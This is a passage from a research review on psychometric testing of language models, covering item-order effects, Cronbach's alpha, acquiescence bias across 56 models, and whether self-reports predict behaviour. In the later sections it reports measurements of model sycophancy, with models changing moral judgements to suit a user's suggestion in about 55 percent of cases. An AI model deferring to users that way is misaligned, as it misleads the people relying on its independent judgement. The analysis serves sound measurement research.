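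A smaller experiment in *CAPE*, with three wordings of each item, offers some support. Adding the history raised the agreement rate from 47 to 73 percent in Llama-3.3-70B and from 54 to 63 percent in Llama-3.1-405B, but lowered it from 55 to 51 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

A simple invented model shows how the history can work in both directions. Let dₜ be the difference between a model's answer to item t in one run and its usual answer to that item. Then:

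dₜ = c dₜ₋₁ + s eₜ

Here eₜ is the effect that the run's wording of the item would have without a history, c is the share of the previous deviation that carries over, and s is the share of the wording effect that remains when the model can see its earlier answers. If the wording effects are unrelated and have a variance of 1, the variance of the answers settles at

s² / (1 − c²)

Without a history, the carryover c is 0 and the effect of the wording s is 1, so the standard deviation is 1. Suppose a history raises c to 0.6. If the wording keeps its full effect, the standard deviation rises to 1.25, because each chance deviation carries into the following answers. If the history also reduces s to 0.6, the standard deviation falls to 0.75, even though carryover is just as strong. Large models may be steadier because their earlier answers make them less sensitive to the wording of the next item,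 while small models may mainly pass their deviations on. This is only a possibility, because the experiments don't measure c and s separately.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Personality at Scale* (2024), Tosato, Lemay and colleagues gave 13 models the Big Five Inventory in batches of 11 items and a 100-item questionnaire in batches of 10, each in 100 random orders at a temperature of 0. The answers varied more when the conversation kept the earlier batches. This is less surprising than the paper suggests, because a new order has more ways to change an answer when more items can influence it. In the Big Five Inventory, at most ten other items can influence an answer without the history, and up to 43 can with it.

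When the items came one at a time with a history, small models varied widely and large ones became more consistent. The paper describes this as a reversal of the effect of history in large models. Isolated items at a temperature of 0 should not vary with order, so the comparison is presumably with the batches. For the same reason, the rewordings in PERSIST are a clearer test.

### How stable averages and unstable answers fit together

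Huang and colleagues looked at trait averages, while PERSIST's main measure concerns single answers. Suppose that each of a trait's n items has a standard deviation of σ across orders, after reverse scoring, and that any two items have a correlation of ρ across orders. The standard deviation of the trait score is then

σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Most traits in the Big Five Inventory have eight or nine items. With nine items and σ = 0.3, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.10 if the items change independently, 0.22 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.30 if they all move together. A standard deviation of 0.10 would have been too small to detect among the other sources of variation in Huang and colleagues' experiment, while 0.30 is between a third and almost half of the typical spread between people.

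The correlation ρ depends on how the model uses its history. If a new order changes a few unrelated answers, the changes mostly cancel within a trait. If the early answers determine what kind of respondent the model presents, all the items of a trait move in the same direction, and so does the profile. This may have happened to Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B with grouped items. Neither study reports ρ, but anyone with the individual answers could calculate it.

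The findings also conflict partly because the studies tested different models. The stable trait averages come mostly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, whereas PERSIST shuffled the items at a temperature of 0 only for models with public weights, most of them small. Llama-3.1-8B is in both *CAPE* and PERSIST, and it did poorly in both. PERSIST did not test any GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 model in its 250 orders, so it is unclear whether those models' single answers are as steady as their averages.

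Item order can matter even if the average for every trait is stable. Earlier items can change how later ones relate to a trait without changing the average answers, as in the human experiments in *The Item Context Effect*. This matters to researchers studying the structure of the answers, though those who want only trait scores can ignore it.

### Near-certain answers

At a temperature of 0, the model reports only its most probable answer, so an order effect either doesn't show or moves the answer by at least a whole step on the scale. An item can therefore seem unaffected by order just because the model was very certain of its answer. If an earlier item lowers the probability of Yes from 99.9 to 99 percent, for example, the answer is still Yes. But the log-odds, which Armstrong used to measure the effect of planted answers, fall by 2.3. The same fall would lower a probability of 70 percent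 to 19 percent and change the answer to No.

Kang's audit of question pairs used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Kang called a pair near-certain if the model gave one answer a probability above 99 percent in more than half of the measurements. In 14 of the 18 near-certain pairs, reversing the order of the questions still moved the two rates of agreement by more than 30 percentage points in total. In the other four, the rates moved by less than three points. Near-certainty therefore did not always hide order effects, but it made them either very large or very small.

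Kang wanted to know whether these effects follow a rule that holds approximately for people, called the QQ (quantum question) equality. A Gallup poll from 1997 illustrates it. Half of the respondents judged whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then judged Al Gore, and the other half began with Gore:

| Order | Clinton honest | Gore honest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% |
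| Gore first | 57% | 68% |

The ratings clearly depended on the order. But the share of people who gave the two politicians different answers was almost the same, at 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other. The QQ equality is the rule that this share should not depend on the order:

P(answers differ | A first) = P(answers differ | B first)

Earlier research found that the equality held closely in 72 sets of survey and laboratory data. Its name comes from the model that predicts it, which uses mathematics from quantum theory. The name does not imply that any process in the brain or the computer is quantum.

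Kang proves that copying the previous answer at a fixed rate r predicts the same equality. If a and b are the probabilities of Yes to each question when it comes first, then:

P(answers differ) = (1 − r)[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

This stays the same if a and b are swapped, so the order makes no difference. With the poll's first-position ratings of 50 and 68 percent and r = 0.4, copying predicts second-position ratings of 57 percent for Clinton and 61 percent for Gore, very close to the real ones. It also predicts that 30 percent of people give different answers, which is too many. The formula treats the answers as otherwise unrelated, but people who trusted one of the two politicians probably tended to trust the other.

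Researchers can use the equality to test for copying at a fixed rate. If a model's answers break it, such copying can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B's answers broke it by more than the two percentage points Kang allowed in 13 of the 18 pairs. In one pair that satisfied it, the order effect was still large, with the model answering Yes to both questions 39 percent of the time in one order and never in the other. Its two answers always matched in both orders, so the share of differing answers was zero each time.

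That last result means we shouldn't read much into the verdicts. When almost every answer is certain, the equality can hold or fail because one answer flipped, whatever process produced the answers. Swapping the letters of the answer options was enough to change the verdict for four of the 13 pairs with lettered options. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent from a given year left seven of eight pairs near-certain. The audit covers one small model and questions about politics and society, so the 13 violations may not carry over to personality items. Its advice still applies to them, though. Researchers should check that the probabilities aren't nearly all 0 or 1 before interpreting them as if they came from a group of people.

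### Shuffling and taking the median

Some researchers now treat item order as noise to average out. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play particular users and fill in 18 BFI-2 items, three for each of six narrower traits. Each simulated user answered the items five times, each time in an independently shuffled order, and the researchers took the median score for each trait.

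Taking the median of five runs works well when few orders change the score. If one order in ten changes it, the median changes less than 1 percent of the time, because at least three of the five runs must be affected. If four orders in ten do, the median changes about 32 percent of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the median alone, so the spread of the five scores is also worth reporting.

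Researchers with thousands of simulated people can check the effect of order at lower cost by rerunning the whole survey with the items in random order. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to answer a media survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans. Each simulated person answered the full questionnaire in one call, with the items in the same order. They reported watching short videos less often than real Koreans do. The fixed order could have caused this error across the whole panel, so Kim and Cho repeated the survey in randomised order. The underestimate persisted, so the fixed order was not its main cause.

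Neither remedy removes an effect that occurs regardless of item order. GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of the scale when more items shared a prompt, in every order Salecha and colleagues tried. That shift would be present in all five shuffled copies of a 20-item batch, and therefore in their median.

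## Why do whole-inventory profiles look more coherent, and is the coherence real?

A profile looks coherent when the answers to each trait's items agree with one another, as when a respondent who reports worrying often also reports getting upset easily and seldom being relaxed. Researchers who test language models often treat a high Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, as a sign of a real trait. But a high alpha can also come from a tendency to agree with whatever an item says, from a description of a person in the prompt, or from the influence of the model's earlier answers.

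### What alpha measures

Take a scale of k items and reverse-score the items that need it. If r is the average correlation between two items, then:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a researcher gives a ten-item scale to one model 200 times with the same prompt, and the model rates each item 2 in half of the runs and 4 in the other half. If each item has its own context, the answers are independent, so the average correlation between items (r) and alpha are both close to 0. If earlier answers stay in the context and carryover raises r to 0.6, alpha is 6 / 6.4, or 0.94. Each item averages 3 in both cases, so the average profile is the same.

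Alpha also rises with the number of items. Salecha and colleagues found an alpha above 0.93 across all 100 items of their inventory, which measure five different traits. With that many items, an average correlation of only about 0.12 between items is enough to produce an alpha that high.

Item averages can't show whether answers are coherent. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) gives an extreme example with two yes/no questions. In one population, half of the people answer Yes to both questions and half answer No to both. In the other, half answer Yes to only the first question and half answer Yes to only the second. Each question gets 50 percent Yes in both populations, but the correlation between the answers is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second.

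### Coherence needs something that varies

A correlation between items requires answers that differ from run to run or from respondent to respondent. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average answers that one combination of model and prompt gives to two items over many runs. Across all runs of all combinations, the covariance of the answers is:

cov(x₁, x₂) = mean of cov(x₁, x₂) within each combination + cov(μ₁, μ₂) between combinations

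When items are given one at a time, answers to different items have zero covariance across repeated runs of the same model and prompt. Any coherence must therefore come from differences between models or between prompts, such as different descriptions of a person. When the model sees its earlier answers, they can influence its later ones and add covariance even if the model and prompt stay the same.

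In practice, one model with one prompt may not vary its answers at all. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tried giving the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without describing a person to simulate. Most items got the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1, and an answer that never changes can't correlate with anything. Most reported alphas for language models are therefore calculated across simulated people or across different models, and the two can give very different results.

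Serapio-García and colleagues calculated reliability for their 1,250 simulated respondents, presenting each item in a separate context. The reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. An instruction-trained model can therefore produce highly coherent profiles while seeing only one item at a time, as long as all of a respondent's items come with the same description.

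Huang, Li and Shao obtained nearly the opposite result. They trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on real answers to surveys about personal values and teachers' confidence in their own abilities. The models then answered as simulated people, each described only by background details such as age and education. When the models answered each question separately, their alpha differed from the human value by 0.36 to 0.83 on average, depending on the model, the survey and the test. When the input also included the simulated person's earlier answers, the average difference was 0.08 to 0.13.

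The length of the scales probably explains part of this disagreement. Each trait in the IPIP-NEO-300 has 60 items, so an average correlation of 0.24 is enough for an alpha of 0.95. The scales in the two surveys have two to four items, and with four items the same correlation gives an alpha of 0.56. Huang, Li and Shao also drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities, which adds independent noise to every item, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues always took the most probable option. A person's age and education may also be weak predictors of their values, in which case answers given separately would have little in common.

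### Copied numbers and reverse-keyed items

Carryover from earlier answers raises alpha on any scale if the model keeps answering as one consistent respondent, but not necessarily if it copies its earlier ratings, because copying ignores whether an item is reverse-keyed.

Suppose copying produces a correlation of 0.6 between any two raw answers. Reverse scoring leaves this at 0.6 for two items with the same keying but changes it to −0.6 for two items with opposite keying. For a ten-item scale, the results are:

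| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation after scoring | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

A model that answered as one consistent respondent with the same strength would have an alpha of 0.94 in every row. A negative alpha means that the scored items mostly cancel one another out, and it can't be read as a proportion.

A drop in alpha as the share of reverse-keyed items grows is evidence that the content of the items matters little. It does not show whether earlier answers cause the drop, because differences in response bias would produce it without any copying.

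### Trait and response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 56 instruction-trained models, 46 of them with public weights and 10 proprietary, treating each model as one respondent. They describe an answer x as:

x = m + s(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and e is noise. The sign s is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

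On a scale from 1 to 5, the average raw answer is θ + b for forward-keyed items and 6 − θ + b for reverse-keyed ones, where θ is the trait and b is the bias. Half the difference between the two averages is the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus 3, is the bias. If a model averages 4.0 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, its estimated trait is 3.2, only slightly above the midpoint, and its estimated bias is 0.8, a strong tendency to agree.

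The same reasoning works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the forward-keyed items will have low averages on the reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will rise together. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same 300-item inventory:

| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
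|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents. For neuroticism, that share is 84 percent in models and 9 percent in people. Across the five traits, it is 81 to 90 percent in models and 9 to 16 percent in people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' correlations, but they are still between +0.55 and +0.74.

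More capable models had modestly less bias. Among the open-weight models, bias fell slightly with size, but the relationship was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased. Their bias was close to a typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice a typical person's for openness and extraversion.

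These shares describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. If developers train all models towards a similar character, the models will differ little in their traits, and even a small bias will explain most of the remaining differences. Zierahn and colleagues' results fit this possibility, since differences between their 244 models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. But a common character should also produce trait estimates far from the midpoint, and in Meyer and colleagues' main run the estimates clustered near the midpoint.

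### Reliability that depends on keying

Meyer and colleagues then extended the analysis to 29 scales and tasks, including 24 on risk-taking, in which between 0 and about 50 percent of the items were reverse-keyed. For instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. For balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items.

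In people, it was −0.41. People also answer somewhat less consistently when a questionnaire has more reverse-keyed items, but their answers remain clearly consistent on balanced questionnaires. The models answered more consistently than people when all the items were keyed in the same direction, and less consistently when the keying was mixed.

Trouble with negation is unlikely to explain the result. One of the questionnaires, an impulsiveness scale, has an explicit negation in only 1 of its 30 items. When Meyer and colleagues removed the negated reverse-keyed items from the personality inventory, the correlations in the table above changed by at most 0.08.

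Each item had its own context in this main run, so copying earlier answers can't have caused the pattern. One-sided questionnaires can therefore produce high alphas in single-item administration without any coherent character behind the answers.

### Does the pattern change when other items are visible?

Meyer and colleagues repeated the reliability analysis on the open-weight models under ten conditions. They varied whether the model could see the preceding items, whether it wrote its answer or the researchers read it from the model's probabilities, and whether the answer options appeared in the usual or reverse order. In some conditions, the model saw the preceding items with answers recorded from human participants. The correlation between keying and apparent reliability stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

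This shows that visible items do not remove the dependence on keying. It is weaker evidence of how coherent the answers become, because the correlation measures how closely reliability follows keying, not how high reliability is. If a history raised the average item correlation from 0 to 0.3 on balanced instruments and from 0.6 to 0.9 on one-sided ones, the answers would be much more coherent on both, but the correlation with keying would stay the same.

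The check also presented the items in sequence rather than as a complete inventory in one prompt. It left out the proprietary models, which had the least bias and may be better at using a long context. The forward-reverse correlations from these conditions would be more informative, because if they turned negative once the models saw the other items, the models would differ mainly in their traits, as people do.

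Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to three models, each playing 100 invented people, once with a new context for every item and once with all the earlier items and answers in the context. The fit index in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the data match the assumption that all the items of a trait reflect a single factor. Researchers usually require at least 0.95.

| Model | Alpha, separate items | Alpha, with history | Fit, separate items | Fit, with history |
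|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Alpha was higher with the history in all three models, but most of the coherence was there without it and must have come from the descriptions of the invented people. The increase for Llama 2 is larger than it looks, because alpha changes slowly near the top of its range. With 12 items per trait, a rise from 0.85 to 0.94 means the average correlation between items rose from about 0.32 to 0.57. For GPT-4, it rose from about 0.43 to 0.49.

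The human alpha for this inventory is 0.87, so GPT-4 and Llama 2 with a history were more coherent than people by this measure. But in people, a statistical analysis of the 60 items yields five groups, one for each trait, with forward- and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. No model produced these groups with either way of asking, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items. Without that separation, a balanced scale should have a low alpha after reverse scoring, though the raw answers could still have a high one. Llama 2's 0.94 may therefore partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

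Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha is meaningless as a measure of reliability here, because it assumes that one factor underlies all the items of a trait. The objection is sound, but the fit index alone doesn't separate models from people very well. The fit was only 0.79 for people, about the same as for GPT-4 with a history. The difference became clear when the researchers allowed three narrower factors within each trait, which raised the fit to 0.90 for people and lowered it to 0.55 or less for GPT-4. However, 100 simulated respondents are few for a model of 60 items, which may have made the fit look worse than it is.

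Another of their experiments comes close to isolating carryover. They gave the models no description of a person, set the answer to the first item to one of the five options, and asked the other 59 items in the same conversation. Setting the first answer was enough to make the later ones vary, which they had mostly not done before. But the variation again did not follow the five traits. Llama 2's answers formed two groups, and GPT-4 separated forward- and reverse-keyed items even less than when it played invented people. So carryover can make answers correlate without organising them into the traits the inventory is supposed to measure.

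### Evidence of real structure in separate answers

The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are harder to dismiss as response bias. Meyer and colleagues point out that between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each trait in the IPIP-NEO-300 are reverse-keyed. If the different prompts had changed only how readily the model agreed, alpha would have been near zero or negative. A value above 0.9 on this inventory means that the model adjusted its answers to the items' content and did so consistently, even though the items shared only the description and instructions.

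Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the scores with those from the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Scores for the same trait on the two inventories had an average correlation of 0.90 for their largest model, Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, and for GPT-4o. The simulated people therefore ranked in nearly the same order on both inventories, even though the models answered each item separately.

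However, scores for different traits were also correlated. The average correlation between different traits was about 0.39 in Flan-PaLM 540B, 0.51 lower than the average for the same trait, and about 0.56 in GPT-3.5. In humans, the Big Five are only weakly correlated. Part of the coherence may therefore come from one broad difference between the simulated people, such as how pleasant a character each description suggests, rather than from five separate traits.

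Studies of models answering without a description suggest the same. In Zierahn and colleagues' data, four of the Big Five merged into a single factor, with correlations of at least 0.92. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotions and values, sending each item in a separate request. They calculated one score per questionnaire. The dimension along which the models differed most explained 47.1 percent of the variance in these scores, and the next explained 12.0 percent.

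To find out what this dimension means, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with items that attribute an inner life to the respondent and less with socially desirable items. The students' ratings explained 22.1 percent of the variation in how strongly the items related to the dimension, which leaves much of its meaning unclear.

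A simple habit of agreeing can't explain the dimension, because agreement with every item would then rise along it. Agreement with some items fell instead, including items about loneliness and impulsive behaviour. The models' answers therefore have a shared structure that depends on the items' content and does not require a shared context. But this structure spans the questionnaires and does not match the human traits they were written to measure.

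This finding also suggests another interpretation of what Meyer and colleagues call response bias. A model that denies having feelings will reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Their formula counts this as a tendency towards low numbers, even though the model rejects both items because of their content. If this happens often, the bias should be stronger for items about feelings than for items about observable conduct, such as keeping a tidy desk. The answers still wouldn't measure neuroticism, so a trait score based on them would be no more valid.

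### Coherent answers with too little variety

Answers can also be too uniform even when alpha is close to the human value. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to questions about using PCs and mobile devices. The models' alpha was about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human value, although their answers varied only about half as much. Alpha depends on the ratio of the individual items' variance to the total score's variance. Both variances were smaller for the models by similar proportions, so the ratio was almost the same as for humans.

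The simulated data lacked people with the lowest scores. Among 374 real respondents who had not used the internet in the past month, 69 percent chose the lowest option for every PC question, but none of the 25 simulated people with the same background did.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found a similar lack of variety when 37 models answered 68 questions about work in the role of real Lithuanian employees. A simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. They describe the simulated respondents as too coherent and warn that this inflates measures such as alpha.

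*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) recommends checking the average item correlation and the item variances separately. If the correlation is higher than in people and the variances are lower, the model is probably producing stereotypes, in which all the answers follow from one idea of the person. A real person can be sociable and still hate parties, and alpha will be higher for simulated people who never have such quirks.

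### A better impression or closer attention?

Salecha and colleagues attribute GPT-4's shift in larger batches to social desirability bias, but a model's answers might also depend more on the items' content when it sees several of them together. Given a single statement such as "I keep my cool", a model may just pick a number near the middle. Twenty statements may make it clearer that the task is to describe a character, and the model may then give the favourable description it learned in training. In that case, the single-item scores would be less accurate.

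Response bias cancels out on a balanced scale, so a reduction in it could not produce the shift alone. The content of the items would also have to affect the answers more strongly. An additional factor g in Meyer and colleagues' formula can represent this:

x = m + g·s(θ − m) + b + e

If closer attention only increased g, every trait score would move away from the midpoint in proportion to its distance from it, and a score of exactly 3 would not move. But GPT-4's extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74, about as much as scores that started further away. This is evidence against a uniform increase in attention, though it doesn't rule out the attention explanation, since g could have been close to zero for extraversion items when the model was given them one at a time.

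A comparison of forward- and reverse-keyed items at each batch size would be a better test. A researcher can calculate one trait score from the forward-keyed items and another from the reverse-keyed items after reverse scoring. The gap between them is twice the bias. In the following invented example for conscientiousness, the overall score rises from 3.25 to 4.20 under both explanations:

| Condition | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items, scored | Gap |
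|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item per prompt | 3.70 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| 20 items, closer attention | 4.20 | 4.20 | 0.00 |
| 20 items, better impression only | 4.65 | 3.75 | 0.90 |

If the model's answers depend more on item content, the two scores should converge. If the answers only shift towards a more likeable character and are as biased as before, both scores should rise by the same amount. Both effects could also occur together, and scores close to 5 would be hard to interpret because they have little room to rise.

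The existing evidence gives little support to the closer-attention explanation, at least for the models tested. When Meyer and colleagues' open-weight models saw the preceding items, reliability still depended on keying, and a history did little to help Sühr and colleagues' models separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. Neither study varied the batch size. Salecha and colleagues did, but their all-forward and all-reverse versions don't answer the question, because the added negations changed the sentences as well as the keying. Their standard inventory contains both kinds of items in the original wording, and they have published the models' verbatim answers, so other researchers could calculate the gap for GPT-4 without running it again.

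## Do answers that agree within one session predict behaviour outside it?

Psychologists usually want a personality score to predict both how people answer and what they do. Someone who scores high in conscientiousness, for example, should miss fewer deadlines than someone who scores low. This property is called predictive validity, and alpha doesn't measure it.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, with one statement per prompt. They were then tested for risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction known from research on people,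 compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Two features of the design could explain this result even if the scores reflected something real. The study used broad traits to predict specific actions, and such correlations rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. The models also answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, varied both features.

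### Two questionnaires and four tasks

The first questionnaire was again the Big Five Inventory, whose items describe a person in general (for example, as talkative or as worrying a lot) rather than in a particular situation.

The second was based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. It holds that people's intention to do something depends on their attitude towards it, the social pressure they feel to do it (the subjective norm), and how much control they think they have over it. The intention then leads to the behaviour. The questions therefore concern one action in one situation. For a card game, one item is "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", followed by the name of the game and the number of rounds. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

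For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues wrote two versions of these questions, each about a different strategy:

| Task | What the model does | Strategies in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds. Cards earn points, but a loss card wipes out the round's gains and adds a penalty. | Avoiding losses; seeking gains |
| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, then judges each again after the user suggests the opposite answer. | Independent judgement; deferring when uncertain |
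| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence, then sees its answer and rates its confidence again. | Matching confidence to accuracy; keeping confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White. | Unbiased sorting; fast, intuitive sorting |

The 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each ran under 27 settings, combining three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds. With two strategies per task, this gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two within each model, scoring behaviour by how well it fitted the strategy in the questions. A positive correlation means that a model's behaviour fits a strategy better when the model endorses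 it more strongly.

The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in one condition and in separate conversations with the same settings in the other. No prompt included an instruction to act consistently with the questionnaire answers.

### Agreement that depends on the conversation

When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit-bias task and 0.25 with it. The table shows the correlations for each task, using the attitude questions for honesty and the intention questions for the others. The last two columns show how closely the self-reports and the behaviour in one condition matched those in the other:

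| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Match of self-reports | Match of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Across the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's link went from 0.75 in a single conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, and Llama 3.3's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

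A few models also account for most of the 0.53 for honesty. To average correlations, the researchers first converted each one with the formula

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Averaging correlations after a Fisher transformation is standard practice, but it gives very high correlations extra influence. A correlation of 0.97 becomes 2.09, while one of 0.15 stays at 0.15. Three models had honesty correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate conversations, and seven had 0.15 or less. A regression that weights the models more evenly gives 0.34.

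The Big Five Inventory barely predicted behaviour in either condition. The most predictive trait for each task correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07. In the shared conversation, 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so that chance would produce. Only one of the three was in the expected direction.

### A shared cause or priming

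Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a self-report and behaviour might agree. One is a shared cause, meaning that something lasting in the model, such as the effects of its training, shapes both. The other is priming, in which the questionnaire shapes the behaviour because it is still in the context. With b for the behaviour, T for the task, and q and r for the questionnaire's items and answers as before, the probability of the behaviour is:

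Same conversation: p(b | q₁, …, qₙ, r₁, …, rₙ, T)

Separate conversations: p(b | T)

A shared cause can act whether or not the questionnaire and the behavioural task are in the same conversation, but priming can act only when they are. A lower correlation in separate conversations doesn't prove that priming was at work, because the self-reports could have changed instead of the behaviour. The last two columns of the table therefore compare the self-reports and the behaviour across the two conditions. For sycophancy, the self-reports matched fairly well but the behaviour did not match at all, so the questionnaire had changed what the models did. In three models, the correlation between the two sets of behaviour was around −0.9, a near-complete reversal.

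The average behaviour of the 11 models shows how large these changes were:

| Questions earlier in the conversation | Answers changed to suit the user | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |
| Independent judgement / avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain / seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

Answering the Big Five Inventory changed behaviour considerably, although none of its items mentions card games or moral dilemmas. This can happen even though the inventory's scores failed to predict behaviour. If answering it makes a model turn over four more cards in every run, the average rises, but runs with higher openness scores aren't necessarily riskier.

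Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the inventory puts traits and values into the context, and that the model then takes them into account. But any long block of ratings might have a similar effect. A questionnaire of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as the weather, would help distinguish these explanations.

When the questions switched from one strategy to the other, behaviour on the sycophancy task moved by 7.5 standard deviations and the self-reports by only 0.9. On the implicit bias task, behaviour moved by 0.7 and the self-reports by 3.0. Across the four tasks, the correlation in separate conversations, whether positive or negative, was stronger when the self-reports moved more relative to the behaviour. This fits the idea that priming dominates where behaviour is easy to move, but four tasks are too few to establish a rule.

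### How much stable behaviour can prove

Behaviour was most stable on the implicit bias test, where models that endorsed unbiased sorting still sorted words by stereotype. The researchers think both results come from training that taught the models to reject bias in what they say but left the stereotyped associations in place.

That may be right, but the negative correlation is weak evidence for it, because a model whose behaviour never changes can produce one. Suppose a model is strongly biased in every run, so that its behaviour scores 0.2 for fitting the unbiased strategy and 0.8 for fitting the intuitive one. If the model rates its intention to follow the unbiased strategy at 7 and the intuitive one at 3, the correlation between intention and fit is −1. The correlation will be just as strong in separate conversations as long as the model keeps giving those ratings.

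To test whether larger changes in self-report went with larger changes in behaviour, the researchers subtracted one strategy's results from the other's under the same setting. This raised the correlation for risk-taking in the shared conversation from 0.22 to 0.46 but lowered the one for sycophancy from 0.47 to −0.02. The sycophancy result therefore came mainly from the contrast between the two sets of questions, and stronger endorsement in a particular run did not go with a larger change in behaviour. The check doesn't work for honesty because its two strategies aren't opposites, and the researchers call their case for a shared cause of the honesty results provisional.

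Even if self-reports and behaviour are still linked when they are measured in separate conversations, the link may not come from the model's training. The paired conversations had the same system prompt, and one of the three prompts told the model that it was a helpful assistant. Such a prompt can influence both the self-report and the behaviour, even though the model has no memory of one conversation during the other.

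### Did the Big Five have a fair chance?

Differences in a single model's Big Five scores hardly repeated from one conversation to another. When the researchers gave the inventory again under the same settings in another conversation, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism. Most of the variation was noise, which can't predict behaviour in a separate conversation.

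The researchers also had the models play 30 characters, such as a retired businessman or a racing driver. This made some self-reports much more repeatable, raising the correlation for openness from 0.01 to 0.61, but it did not restore the link with behaviour. With the specific questions, the correlation in separate conversations was only 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models previously without a clearly positive link gained one.

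For the Big Five, the main comparison across separate conversations is less informative because it used neuroticism, conscientiousness and agreeableness, whose scores were hard to repeat even with characters (0.06 to 0.17). Openness, the most repeatable trait, correlated at 0.21 with risk-taking when the inventory and the card game shared a conversation. That is about as strong as such correlations usually get in people, but it is one result among several and could be due to chance or priming.

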